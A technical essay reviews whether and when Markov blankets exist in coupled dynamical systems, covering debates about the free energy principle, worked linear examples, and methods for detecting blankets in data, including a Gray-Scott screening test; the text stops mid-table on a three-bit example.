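Philosophers have used blankets to argue about whether a mind can extend beyond the head. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down addresses in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because it plays the role that memory plays for other people. Hohwy argues against such extensions by placing the mind inside a blanket, from which it must infer everything outside. Clark thinks that an agent can have several blankets at once and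 that they can change over time. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein also use blankets to defend a boundary that sometimes includes parts of the environment.

A small network shows why they can all do so. Otto reads a museum's address in a guidebook, his brain registers it, he writes it in the notebook and forgets it. Later he looks it up, and his brain directs his steps. The variables form a chain:

guidebook → earlier brain state → notebook → later brain state → steps.

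If the later brain state is internal, its blanket is the notebook and the steps, so the notebook is part of the boundary. If we add Otto's retinal image between the notebook and the later brain state, the image replaces the notebook in the blanket, and the notebook is outside. If both brain states, the notebook and the image are internal, the blanket is the guidebook and the steps, and the notebook is inside. Conditional independence holds in all three cases. Friston's further restrictions on the dynamics might exclude some candidates in a more realistic model, but by his own account many would remain.

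Facchin also objects that if the parts of a mind are defined as whatever lies within its blanket, and "internal" also means within the blanket, then every part of a mind is internal by definition and minds can never extend outwards. But part of the dispute is about facts, such as whether a notebook or a device can do what a part of the brain does, and a definition can't settle those.

In another commentary, Hipólito and van Es accept that the boundary depends on the question and see no problem with that. To explain how a baseball player catches a fly ball, we might study the player, the ball and the field. To explain how the same player plays the game, we would add the other players and the score. They think an ontology beyond what our research questions require would serve no purpose. This is a workable rule for scientists, but it doesn't settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind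 regardless of what we are studying.

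## When a coupled system has a Markov blanket

In a Bayesian network, the diagram shows where the Markov blanket is. But organisms and their surroundings interact continuously, and each part carries traces of what its neighbours did earlier. So even if the inside of a cell touches the outside only through the membrane, the two are generally not independent given the membrane's present state. Much of the mathematical debate about the free energy principle between 2020 and 2022 concerned the special cases in which they are independent.

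### The steady state of a noisy linear system

Most of the debate used linear systems, because their steady states can be solved exactly. Each variable changes at a rate that depends on the present values of all the variables, plus noise:

dx/dt = Jx + ω.

The entry Jᵢⱼ of the coupling matrix J gives the strength with which variable j pushes variable i. If it is zero, j has no direct effect on i. The noise ω has covariance 2Γ, and in the examples below Γ is the identity matrix, so every variable receives independent noise of the same strength. If no disturbance grows without limit, the system settles into a Gaussian steady state, whose covariance matrix Σ solves

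JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2Γ = 0.

The first two terms describe how the couplings change the covariances and the third what the noise adds. At steady state they cancel.

In a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in H = Σ⁻¹ is zero. A blanket between internal and external states therefore requires every entry of H that links an internal variable to an external one to be zero.

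### A chain without a blanket

Take three variables that each decay at rate 1, where the first drives the second and the second drives the third:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ω₁
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂ + ω₂
dx₃/dt = x₂ − x₃ + ω₃

The first and third variables never touch. Solving the steady-state equation gives these variances and covariances:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 3/2 | 7/8 |
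| x₃ | 1/4 | 7/8 | 15/8 |

The covariance of x₁ and x₃ given the present value of x₂ is

Σ₁₃ − Σ₁₂Σ₂₃/Σ₂₂ = 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8)/(3/2) = −1/24.

The entry of H for the pair is 4/109, and their partial correlation (the correlation that remains once x₂ is known) is about −0.04, so x₂ is not a blanket.

The dependence comes from the recent past of x₂, which x₃ has been accumulating. Suppose x₂ is at zero now and x₁ is high. Then x₁ has probably been pushing x₂ up, so x₂ was probably a little below zero a moment ago, and x₃ is probably slightly below its average. x₁ provides some information about whether x₂ has been rising or falling, which the present value of x₂ doesn't show.

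The effect is small and shrinks quickly as the coupling weakens. If both couplings have strength c, the conditional covariance is −c⁴/(16 + 8c²), which is −1/288 when c is 0.5 and −1/3 when c is 2. When c is 1, an analyst would need a few thousand independent readings to distinguish the covariance from zero.

Now suppose neighbouring variables influence each other with strength 0.5 in both directions. The outer variables have a correlation of 1/3, but their covariance given x₂ is exactly zero, so x₂ is a blanket.

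### Equilibrium and circulation

The symmetric system is at equilibrium, where each change happens as often as its reverse. This condition is called detailed balance, and it means that a film of the system looks the same backwards. In the one-way chain, a disturbance always travels from x₁ to x₃, so a film of it looks different backwards.

To separate the two kinds of motion, physicists write the average flow as f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x), where ℑ(x) = −ln p(x) is large for improbable states. The part with Γ moves the system towards more probable states. The part with Q is the solenoidal flow, which circulates without changing the steady-state distribution. Q is antisymmetric, meaning that its entry for (i, j) is minus its entry for (j, i). In a linear system with a constant Q, this gives

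J = (Q − Γ)H.

At equilibrium Q is zero, and a zero in J, meaning a missing coupling, implies a zero in H. If the energy of an equilibrium system is the sum of one term for the inside and blanket and another for the blanket and outside, the system has a Markov blanket, because the probability factors in the same way. Away from equilibrium, multiplying by Q mixes the entries of H, so a zero in J no longer implies a zero in H. In the chain, Q links x₁ and x₃ with strength 1/4 although they aren't directly coupled.

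### Friston's claim and the counterexamples

Friston's 2013 paper defined a blanket by the absence of direct effects between internal and external states, from external to active states, and from internal to sensory states. His later work defined it by conditional independence at steady state, and he treated the two definitions as interchangeable. In the 2019 monograph, he wrote that a system with a blanket at steady state "must possess flows that depend only upon certain states".

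Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) proved in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that neither definition implies the other. Their first counterexample has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, each decaying at rate 1. All influences that the 2013 pattern allows have strength −2/3, and those it forbids are absent. The entry of H that links internal and external is −12/85, which gives a partial correlation of about 0.15, so the system fits the 2013 pattern but has no Markov blanket.

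The second counterexample is the reverse case, a system that has a Markov blanket even though its inside and outside act on each other directly. The allowed influences have strength −1/2 and the four forbidden ones about −0.08. Their effects cancel exactly, so the inside and outside are independent given the sensory and active variables. An analyst who found this blanket would be wrong to conclude that there is no direct influence across it.

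Biehl and colleagues also showed that satisfying both definitions does not guarantee that the internal state performs inference about the outside. The 2013 version claimed that the internal state encodes a belief about the outside that matches the correct probabilities. Their counterexamples include systems that satisfy both definitions but for which no suitable belief exists, and others where the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Newer versions avoid these counterexamples by using the most likely internal state for each blanket state. But that most likely state depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear in what sense the system's interior encodes a belief.

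### Friston's reply

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accepted that neither condition implies the other. They replied that the principle applies only when both hold, as they do for blankets that emerge from sparse coupling. They admitted that early papers had not made this explicit and that this made much of the critique understandable.

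They then looked for a form of flow that satisfies both conditions. They group internal states with active states and external states with sensory states, and require the entries of Q between the two groups to be zero. They also require active states to be conditionally independent of external states, and sensory states of internal states. Circulation within each group is still possible. They suggest as examples an eardrum oscillating with the sound outside and the brain circuits that generate breathing rhythms.

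Some systems do satisfy this form, including this loop of perception and action:

| Rate of change of | External | Sensory | Active | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sensory | 1 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Active | 0 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 1 |
| Internal | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

The outside drives the sensor, the sensor drives the inside, the inside drives the action, and the action changes the outside. These influences are not symmetric, and the system is out of equilibrium. H still has 1 on its diagonal, −1/2 between neighbours in the order shown, and zero everywhere else, so the inside and outside are exactly independent given the sensor and the action.

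If the analyst also rules out circulation within the groups, the form is much less interesting. Biehl and colleagues showed that the sensory variables then no longer directly affect the internal ones, and the active variables no longer directly affect the external ones. The four kinds of state form a chain, and it is doubtful whether the names "sensory" and "active" still fit. Friston and colleagues call this a special case that may be common where interactions are short-range, as in a cell whose membrane lies over the filaments that move it.

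### How narrow the range is

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often linear systems meet these requirements. They kept the 2013 pattern of influence, assumed weak coupling and expanded H in powers of the coupling strength. To first order, every such system has a blanket. To second order, with unit noise, the entry of H between external and internal states is

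−¼(C_es C_is + C_ea C_ia),

where C_es is the influence of the sensory variable on the external one, C_is its influence on the internal one, and the other two are the corresponding influences of the active variable. If all four are 0.2, the entry is −0.02. It vanishes only if the two products cancel or are both zero.

The formula shows that a blanket variable driving both sides is the main reason they remain dependent given the blanket. Each side retains information about that variable's past, so the two sides stay correlated even when its present value is known. A one-way chain has no such variable, so the formula gives zero for it, and the dependence between its two sides appears only at fourth order.

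Closing the chain into a loop can remove the dependence altogether. In such a loop, the outside drives the sensor, the sensor drives the inside, the inside drives the action, and the action drives the outside. Aguilera and colleagues found that these loops have a blanket to second order but generally lose it when the coupling is strong. However, if all four influences are equal and all four variables decay at the same rate, the blanket is exact at any coupling strength that leaves the system stable. At a strength of 0.5, removing the action's influence on the outside brings back a conditional covariance of −0.003.

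Exact blankets therefore need some balance between the couplings, and counting parameters shows how much. With the noise fixed and one variable of each kind, a loop with the 2013 pattern has twelve free numbers (four decay rates and eight couplings). The form in Friston's reply leaves nine, with seven in H and two in Q. A blanket alone imposes one equation on the twelve. If we chose the twelve at random from a continuous range, the chance of satisfying either condition exactly would be zero.

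Aguilera and colleagues also tested the stronger restriction that there is no circulation between any of the four kinds of state. Their linear systems meet it only when all influences between the kinds are mutual and equal. They object that organisms act on their environments asymmetrically, and that this asymmetry may maintain the difference between inside and outside. They conclude that the required structure occurs only in "a very narrow space of parameters".

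Their second objection applies even when a blanket exists. The free energy principle describes the average rate of change for a given blanket state, and they argue that this can be a poor guide to what the system does. In one example, y and b both decay at rate 1, b pushes y with strength 1.2, and y pushes b with strength −1. Without noise, every trajectory spirals in towards zero. But when b is 1, the typical y is about 0.05 and the average rate of change of y is about +1.15, which suggests that y is moving away from zero. The average ignores that b is also changing.

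Friston replied in 2022 that linear systems are poor models of living things. This defence is weak because the theory's derivations mostly assume Gaussian steady states, and Aguilera and colleagues had also studied systems out of equilibrium. But it remained an open question what happens in nonlinear or larger systems.

### The argument from size

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agreed that sparse coupling doesn't guarantee a blanket, and worked out exactly when it does. Take a linear system in which the internal variable i has no direct effect on the external variable e. Then H_ei is zero if and only if

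Σₖ Q_ek H_ki = 0,

where the sum runs over every variable except e. In the chain, with x₁ as e and x₃ as i, the route through x₂ contributes 24/109 to this sum and the direct entry contributes −20/109. The total is 4/109, which is the entry of H found above.

The condition requires one row of Q and one column of H to be orthogonal. Heins and Da Costa argue that in a large system with local interactions, both will consist mostly of zeros and will rarely have non-zero entries in the same position. If each has five non-zero entries in random positions, the chance that none coincide is 77% with 100 variables and 99.75% with 10,000. Blankets should therefore become more likely as systems grow, though Heins and Da Costa note that this depends on whether Q and H are sparse in natural systems.

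Two things weaken the argument. A blanket requires every internal variable to be independent of every external variable given the blanket, and 100 of each make 10,000 pairs. If each pair has a 99.75% chance of meeting this condition, about 25 would still fail. Local coupling also doesn't make Q sparse. If we extend the one-way chain, the entries of Q that link x₁ to x₂, x₃, x₄ and so on have sizes that halve at each step (1/2, 1/4, 1/8) but never reach zero. Adding variables to the end of the chain leaves the conditional covariance of x₁ and x₃ at −1/24, because later variables don't affect earlier ones.

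Interactions in physical systems tend to be local, so the pairs of variables most likely to remain dependent given the blanket are those just inside and just outside the boundary. Every boundary has such pairs. Locality seems to provide an approximate blanket, in which the remaining dependence is small and concentrated near the boundary. An approximate blanket may be enough for a biologist, but using one requires a threshold for how much dependence is acceptable.

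Heins and Da Costa also examined the sparse coupling conjecture, which Friston and others had proposed for a broad class of systems. It states that if either of two variables has no direct influence on the other, the two are conditionally independent given the rest:

Jᵤᵥ Jᵥᵤ = 0 implies Hᵤᵥ = 0.

This claim covers even pairs with influence in only one direction, so it can't hold for every system. If x₁ drives x₂ and there are no other variables, one of the two couplings is zero, yet x₁ and x₂ have a covariance of 1/2. Heins and Da Costa verify the conjecture for the form in Friston's reply, provided that internal and external states are already independent given the blanket. In nonlinear systems the circulation can vary with the state, so they also require that the circulation between two variables depend only on those two. They think this is plausible for cells or animals that interact with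 their neighbours, and leave checking it to future work.

### Two nonlinear tests

Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, tested two standard nonlinear models. The first joins two Lorenz systems, which are chaotic systems of three equations, through one variable in each. In 2021, Friston, Heins and others had reported a blanket for a Gaussian approximation of this pair's steady state, but they did not claim one for the true distribution.

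Aguilera and colleagues ran ten million trajectories and estimated the conditional mutual information between the two insides from a histogram with 25 bins per variable. The estimate was clearly above zero for the coupled pair. The histogram had 244 million cells, far more than the number of trajectories, and sparse data tend to inflate such estimates. But the same method gave nearly zero for an uncoupled pair, so inflation probably doesn't explain the result. The Gaussian approximation had hidden the dependence because it keeps only means and covariances.

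The second model is a kinetic Ising model, a network of units that each take the value −1 or +1 and update according to the states of their neighbours. It has six units, few enough to compute the steady state exactly, and the inside and outside units were not directly connected. When all couplings were equal, the network was at equilibrium and the conditional mutual information was zero. When the couplings were random and asymmetric, the network was out of equilibrium. Over 10,000 such networks per setting, the conditional mutual information rose with entropy production, a measure of distance from equilibrium. It was especially high near the transition between order and disorder, and Aguilera and colleagues suggest that blankets may be hardest to find near such critical points.

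They acknowledge that both models have only six variables, so the results don't refute the argument from size. The results do count against the idea that nonlinearity alone restores blankets, and they make it clearer that anyone who assumes a living system has an exact blanket at each moment needs a reason beyond its having a membrane.

### Blankets made of histories

The chain fails because it conditions only on the present value of x₂, and x₃ also depends on past values of x₂. If we condition on the whole past of x₂, x₁ and x₃ become independent, because x₃ depends only on that past and its own noise.

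Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl proposed this repair in a commentary on the article by Bruineberg and colleagues. They distinguish time-synchronous blankets, which use the present sensory and active states, from time-unrolled blankets, which use the history of those states. They argue that there is rarely reason to expect a time-synchronous blanket, but that a time-unrolled one follows from mild assumptions.

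Memory is the simplest reason to doubt time-synchronous blankets. A jay that has hidden a seed carries information about where the seed is that is not in what it sees now. Its brain state therefore predicts something about the outside beyond what its present sensations and movements reveal. The blanket condition forbids this because, as Biehl and colleagues note, it implies that internal states predict external ones no better than the blanket does. But the jay learned about the seed only through its senses and acted on it only through its movements, so someone with the full history of both could predict the seed's location equally well without the brain state.

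This works when each blanket variable responds to only one side. The outside may drive the sensors, and the inside may drive the actions. A variable that responds directly to both sides is a collider, and knowing its history makes the two sides dependent. The table shows the partial correlations between inside and outside under the two kinds of conditioning. The coupling is 1 in the first three rows and 0.5 in the next two.

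| System | Given the present blanket | Given its whole past |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ drives both x₁ and x₃ | 0.20 | 0 |
| Chain, x₁ to x₂ to x₃ | −0.04 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ both drive x₂ | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Neighbours push each other equally | 0 | −0.05 |
| One-way loop of four equal influences | 0 | 0 |
| First counterexample of Biehl and colleagues | 0.15 | 0 |

In the last row, the pattern of influence that Friston described in 2013 does not give a blanket of present states, but it does give a blanket of histories. The fourth row shows the reverse. At equilibrium, x₂ is a perfect blanket at each moment, but its history is not a blanket. That history reveals the combined push of x₁ and x₃, so learning that one was high suggests that the other was low. Neither kind of blanket therefore implies the other.

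A time-unrolled blanket is also less like a boundary than a membrane is, because a membrane has a state at each moment, while the blanket is a history that grows with time and that no physical object has to store. The free energy principle's steady-state argument pairs each present blanket state with a belief, so it does not apply unchanged to such histories.

### Causal blankets

*Causal blankets* (2020), by Rosas and colleagues, also uses histories but compresses them. Given two processes, X and Y, such as a candidate individual and its surroundings, two pasts of X are equivalent if, for every past of Y, they give the same probabilities for Y's next state. The active variable records which class of equivalent pasts X's past belongs to. The sensory variable does the same for Y's past and X's next state. Together they form the causal blanket.

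Suppose a thermostat logs the room temperature to a tenth of a degree and turns on the heating below 20 degrees. The log doesn't affect the room, so the active variable is just whether the heating is on. The sensory variable must include the temperature to a tenth of a degree, because the next log entry depends on it. An analyst derives both variables from the dynamics, without having to decide in advance which parts are sensors.

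The method requires neither a steady state nor a process that depends only on its present state, so the disputes over Q and H don't arise. Rosas and colleagues relate how well a causal blanket works as a loop of perception and action to the integrated information of the two processes. But every pair of processes has a causal blanket. The thermostat and its room have one, and so do the left and right halves of the thermostat. Having a causal blanket therefore can't show where an individual ends, and an analyst looking for that boundary would have to compare the blankets of many divisions.

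## Finding a Markov blanket in data

The theorems on when a Markov blanket exists assume that the system's equations are known. A researcher who has only a recording of many variables must search a very large number of candidate blankets. Most attempts either derive the blanket from a map of which variables influence which or fit a model that already contains one.

### Reading a blanket off a map of influences

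Friston's simulated soup, in which he picked out eight internal particles, contained 128 in all. His recipe for finding their blanket, in *Life as we know it* (2013), starts with a square table A that has a row and a column for each particle. The entry in row j and column i is 1 if particle i influenced particle j at any time in the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run, and 0 otherwise. From it he built a second table,

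B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. For any chosen set of particles, A picks out their children, Aᵀ their parents, and AᵀA the other parents of their children. B therefore links each set to its blanket.

To choose the internal particles, he computed the principal eigenvector of B, which gives each particle a weight that is high if the particles linked to it also have high weights. He took the eight particles with the highest weights as internal and used B to identify their blanket.

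The analyst chooses how many elements count as internal, and the blanket depends on that choice. In a row of five elements, each pushing the next, the weights are 0.54, 0.91, 0.99, 0.76 and 0.28. If the analyst asks for one internal element, it is the third, and its blanket is the second and fourth. If the analyst asks for three, they are the middle three, and the blanket is the two ends. The recipe also includes no check that the blanket screens off the internal elements from the external ones. If the elements follow the noisy linear rule of the previous section, with couplings of 1, the first and third still have a conditional covariance of −0.02 given the second and fourth.

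Friston tested whether the cluster depended on its parts. When he stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours electrochemically, the cluster fell apart. He reports no such test for external particles, so it is unclear whether the cluster depends on its blanket more than on any other group of particles of the same size.

The 2019 monograph repeats the procedure, including the choice of eight. In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021) adapted it to brain imaging. They first estimated how strongly each brain region influences each other region. They took the most strongly coupled region as a seed, added regions coupled to it up to a number they specified, and identified the blanket. They did the same with the remaining regions until every region belonged to a group. They then summarised each group by the slowest patterns of activity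 in its blanket and applied the procedure repeatedly to the summaries, which gave larger groups each time.

They had intended this as a practical way to divide imaging data, but they write that the theoretical foundations, and the question of whether the partition is unique, "proved too involved to support a simple and practical procedure". They offer it instead as a case study of how large-scale dynamics can emerge.

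In all these versions a blanket consists of particular elements that stay in place. Friston concluded in 2013 that a candle flame can't have one, because gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. The same reasoning is a problem for organisms, which also replace their matter, though more slowly.

### Fitting a model that contains a blanket

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, allow the boundary to move. Their data are repeated measurements of many elements, such as the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along a burning fuse. They assume that a few hidden variables generate all the measurements.

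The hidden variables form three groups: s for the outside, b for the boundary and z for the inside. In the fuse run, each group had four numbers. The next values of all the hidden variables are a matrix A times their present values, plus a constant and noise. The analyst sets two blocks of A to zero before seeing any data.

| | from s | from b | from z |
|---|---|---|---|
| to s | estimated | estimated | 0 |
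| to b | estimated | estimated | estimated |
| to z | 0 | estimated | estimated |

Each observed element also has a label at each moment: outside, boundary or inside. The label determines which hidden group generates the element's measurements. Labels can change, so a point on the fuse can be outside the flame, then on its boundary, then inside it. An element has to pass through the boundary to switch between inside and outside. Each label can also have several "roles", so burnt and unburnt fuse can both count as outside although they look different.

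The labels and hidden variables are both unknown at the start, so the fitting program alternates between estimating the hidden variables given the current estimate of the labels and re-estimating the labels given the hidden variables. It then updates the matrix, the rules linking hidden variables to measurements, and the probabilities of switching labels. These updates raise a lower bound on the log probability of the data, known as the evidence lower bound, which is variational free energy with the sign reversed. The program therefore minimises free energy, whether or not the flame does.

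Such a search can settle on a poor solution, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each data set and kept the result with the highest bound. The bound also favours models with fewer active hidden variables. Beck and Ramstead use this preference to choose among blankets because, they note, every element has a blanket of some kind at every moment. In their account, the free energy principle can't select the interesting blankets without the additional principle of simplicity.

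### What the method found

The first test was Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass momentum along the row. The others were the fuse, the chaotic Lorenz system, and Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles form something like a cell. The table gives the labels for the first three.

| System | Inside | Boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle, most common solution | Moving balls | Balls in the middle of a collision | Balls nearly at rest |
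| Cradle, second solution | Moving balls on one side | Balls nearly at rest | Moving balls on the other side |
| Fuse | Burning zone | Front and back edges of that zone | Burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz system | Orbit around one lobe | Passage between lobes | Orbit around the other lobe |

The fuse result answers the objection about flames, because the labels travel with the burning zone and, in one run, disappear when the flame goes out. The program sometimes returned a less sensible answer, with the burnt part as the object and the burning zone as its boundary, but the bounds for those solutions were lower. For comparison, Beck and Ramstead applied a force-based method with a fixed blanket to the cradle. It put the object at the middle ball however the balls were moving.

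Beck and Ramstead judge success by whether the labels match human intuition. The cradle shows the limits of this standard, because both solutions seem natural but identify different objects. In the more common solution, the boundary contains no ball most of the time. The Lorenz data describe a single moving point, so the labels divide time rather than matter. Beck and Ramstead interpret this result as one object passing through a phase transition.

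In Particle Lenia, the program could use up to eleven objects and used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Many particles move from one object to another as the cell matures, though a biologist might call this one cell that develops. The labels therefore identify kinds of organisation, and an analyst who wanted to count individuals would still have to decide which successive labels belong to the same individual. Doubrovinski's lineages address that question, but they require interventions.

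### Why the method always returns a blanket

None of these runs could have shown that there was no blanket, because the zeros in A were fixed in advance. Comparing the bounds ranks different ways of placing a blanket but doesn't test whether the system has one. Beck and Ramstead could have fitted a second model in which the two blocks were free to take any value and compared the bounds, but they don't report doing so.

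Even this comparison would be hard to interpret, because an analyst can redefine hidden variables. Suppose the inside and outside push each other directly:

s' = 0.5s + 0.3z
z' = 0.3s + 0.5z.

The sum of the two variables is multiplied by 0.8 at each step and their difference by 0.2, and neither affects the other. If the analyst uses the sum and the difference as hidden variables, the matrix has the required zeros. The restriction comes instead from requiring each element's measurements to depend on only one hidden group.

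The zeros in A also don't guarantee that b screens s from z. Beck and Ramstead argue that if s and z never influence each other directly, their histories are independent given the history of b. But the middle row of A lets every boundary variable respond to both s and z, and, as in the previous section, the history of such a collider doesn't screen them from each other. A system could therefore fit the model perfectly without having a boundary that screens its inside from its outside.

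Beck and Ramstead deny that labelled objects have "some kind of metaphysical significance" and defend labels as useful for prediction and compression. But they say that this version of the method is unreliable for prediction. Its linear dynamics treat everything nonlinear as noise, and the labels drift towards a fixed distribution as soon as the data stop. Compression is therefore the main evidence that a label is a good one.

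### A boundary for a cup

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) applies the method to product design, in a case where the data contain no information about the boundary. It treats the surface of a cup as the cup's Markov blanket and adds a designer's requirements, such as a target temperature for the outer wall. The program maximises the bound minus a penalty for unmet requirements.

He tested it on simulated cups, each with 30 points along its height and seven measurements per point, including temperature and wall thickness. The process that generated the data had the zeros built in. In one experiment he made all 30 points nearly identical, so nothing in the data favored one boundary over another. The program put six points in the boundary in all five runs with the requirements for an espresso cup, and three in all five runs with the requirements for a travel mug. In another he raised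 the target temperature from 25 °C to 80 °C in 18 steps. The boundary had two points up to 76 °C and eleven at 80 °C.

Possati concludes that when the data are uninformative, the requirements constitute the type of object. This may be acceptable to a designer who wants a boundary that does a particular job, but it is a warning to anyone trying to discover individuals, because a consistent answer across runs came entirely from what the analyst asked for.

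His program is also simpler than the method it extends. It assigns each point a label by comparing the point's average over time with the average for each label, then adjusts for the requirements. Shuffling the 50 time steps would not change these averages or the resulting labels, so the experiments don't test whether the method can recover a blanket from dynamics. He describes them as an illustration of the theory's internal consistency, "not as an empirical validation".

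### A test that could fail

Statisticians already have programs that look for blankets by testing for conditional independence. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) compares four of them, one of which puts a variable in the blanket of a target variable exactly when the two remain dependent given all the others. If every variable depends directly on every other, such a program returns them all and so finds no boundary. It also finds the blanket of only one target, which the analyst has to choose beforehand.

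Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, starts instead with things that look like organisms and asks whether their boundaries screen. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that diffuse across a surface and react:

∂u/∂t = Dᵤ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)
∂v/∂t = Dᵥ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v.

The first chemical, u, is food that flows in at a rate set by F. The second, v, turns food into more of itself at the rate uv² and decays at the rate F + k. Under some settings, v gathers into spots that grow and divide, as Pearson reported in 1993. When the spots are crowded, they compete for food and some die. Their interactions are local, so we would expect blankets under the free energy principle.

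He simulated the spots on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, where a typical spot has a radius of about 21 grid points. A program outlined each spot from its concentration of v. The inside variable is the average v in the spot's core, and the outside variable is the average v in a ring 24 points wide just beyond the outline. The blanket is the flux, the net amount of u and of v that diffuses across the outline. One long run gave 96,315 observations of spots in 500 snapshots. Three independent ensembles, of 1,000, 1,000 and 500 runs, gave about 1.4 million more.

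Two of Friston's conditions for blankets held reasonably well. The boundaries moved slowly, by about 3% of a radius in the time the background takes to relax. Food (u) also flowed into every spot and v flowed out. Pearson gives this result little weight because the program defines a spot as a place with high v and low u, so diffusion almost guarantees those directions.

### How much the boundary screens

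The inside and outside of a spot have a correlation of about −0.24, so they share about 6% of their variance. Controlling for flux weakens the correlation to about −0.19. This removes 38% to 40% of the shared linear variance across the long run and all three ensembles, whereas a Markov blanket would remove all of it.

Correlation misses nonlinear dependence, so Pearson also estimated conditional mutual information on samples of 8,000 observations from the long run. He reports it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

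| Known variable | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

Conditioning on the flux raised the dependence between the inside and the outside by 73%, and the increase appeared in all 20 samples. If the flux had screened the inside from the outside, the dependence would have fallen to about zero.

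Pearson's explanation is that flux is a collider, because diffusion across a boundary depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides. Suppose the flux equals the inside concentration minus the outside one. If the flux is 0.1 and the inside is 0.3, the outside must be 0.2, even if the two were unrelated before we learned the flux. He checked this by conditioning on the concentrations at the boundary, which describe the boundary itself rather than the difference between its sides. The dependence then fell, as he expected, but only by 19%.

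The collider effect may also account for some of the linear reduction. At a fixed flux, a higher concentration inside goes with a higher one outside. The original correlation is negative, so part of the apparent screening could come from this positive relation cancelling it.

Pearson checked other explanations, including crowding, spot size and fluctuations of the whole surface, but none removed the effect. The correlation between inside and outside was weakest in the youngest third of spots, which suggests that it builds up during a spot's life. When he outlined the spots by a second method, accounting for flux again raised the nonlinear dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. In pairs of touching spots that this method had to split, however, accounting for flux removed more than half of a small dependence.

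### A band that does screen

A thicker boundary gives a different result. Pearson conditioned on the flux and the average concentrations in a band around the spot, then measured the dependence between the inside of the spot and a ring beyond the band. As a control, he did the same for disks of equal size where there was no spot. The table gives the remaining dependence in nats for each band width, in grid points.

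| | No band | 8 points | 16 points | 24 points | 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

The first figure is higher than the 0.130 above because he measured the outside differently. Values below zero are estimation noise. A band of about one spot radius screens the inside from everything beyond it. Local interactions would be expected to produce this kind of approximate blanket, with the remaining dependence concentrated near the boundary (see the previous section).

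The empty disks also have such a blanket, though a thinner one. Any field in which chemicals diffuse therefore has this band, and finding one doesn't distinguish an organism from a patch of background. The spots differ only in that their influence persists over about 8 more points.

The exact zeros in the table need some caution, because the estimate could miss a small remaining dependence. In a related test, conditioning on seven columns of random numbers lowered the estimate from 0.134 to 0.046, although random numbers can't screen anything. Some of the fall between no band and a band of 8 points may have the same cause. The later falls are more convincing because every band uses the same six averages.

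### Free energy without a blanket

Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, with the outside concentration as the hidden state and the flux as the observation. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, as one might hope for a quantity that living things regulate. But the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, a far simpler measure, followed almost the same curve (correlation 0.93).

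He could compute the free energy whether or not the spot was inferring anything, and the equations that drive the spots don't include that calculation. In his view, a good fit is evidence only if it could have failed, and only the screening test could have failed. The same reasoning applies to Beck and Ramstead's labels. An analyst could test on new data whether a boundary that their method proposes screens the inside from the outside, but neither paper does this.

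### What the test does not rule out

Pearson claims only that a thin blanket defined at the boundary fails in one model at one setting of its parameters. He didn't search over all possible partitions. The inside and outside variables are averages, but averaging can only lower the mutual information between them, so it can't have created the dependence he found. This argument doesn't apply to the blanket variable. Its two flux values describe the boundary only crudely, and a more detailed description might better screen off the inside from the outside.

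The test may also not match the theory exactly. Friston's argument concerns a random system with a steady-state distribution, while the Gray–Scott equations are deterministic. Pearson treats snapshots of a chaotic run as if they came from such a distribution, but he can't prove that they do. The program uses the concentrations themselves to outline spots, which could create some dependence, although the second way of outlining spots makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Pearson wrote the paper with extensive help from Claude on the code, analyses and text, and has published the code, so others can rerun each result.

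He also tested only single moments, but a blanket might consist of histories. The history of the flux may well do no better, because flux is a collider at every moment. Boundary concentrations have the same problem to some degree, because chemicals diffuse into the boundary from both directions.

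## Nested, overlapping and tied individuals

Pearson tested one kind of boundary on objects he had already identified. When a search compares many candidate boundaries, several may do equally well, even in a noiseless system of three bits.

### Three bits and four closed sets

Suppose two agents consult a file that neither of them changes. The file holds one bit, b, and the agents have one-bit states, a and c. At each step an agent switches state if the file contains 1 and stays as it is if the file contains 0:

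b' = b
a' = a xor b
c' = c xor b

All eight combinations are equally likely at the start, and they remain so because the rule never maps two of them to the same one. The table gives the scores in bits for every possible system.

| System | A* | nC | A* per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| {b} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {a} or {c} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {a,b} or {b,c} | 2 | 0 | 1 |
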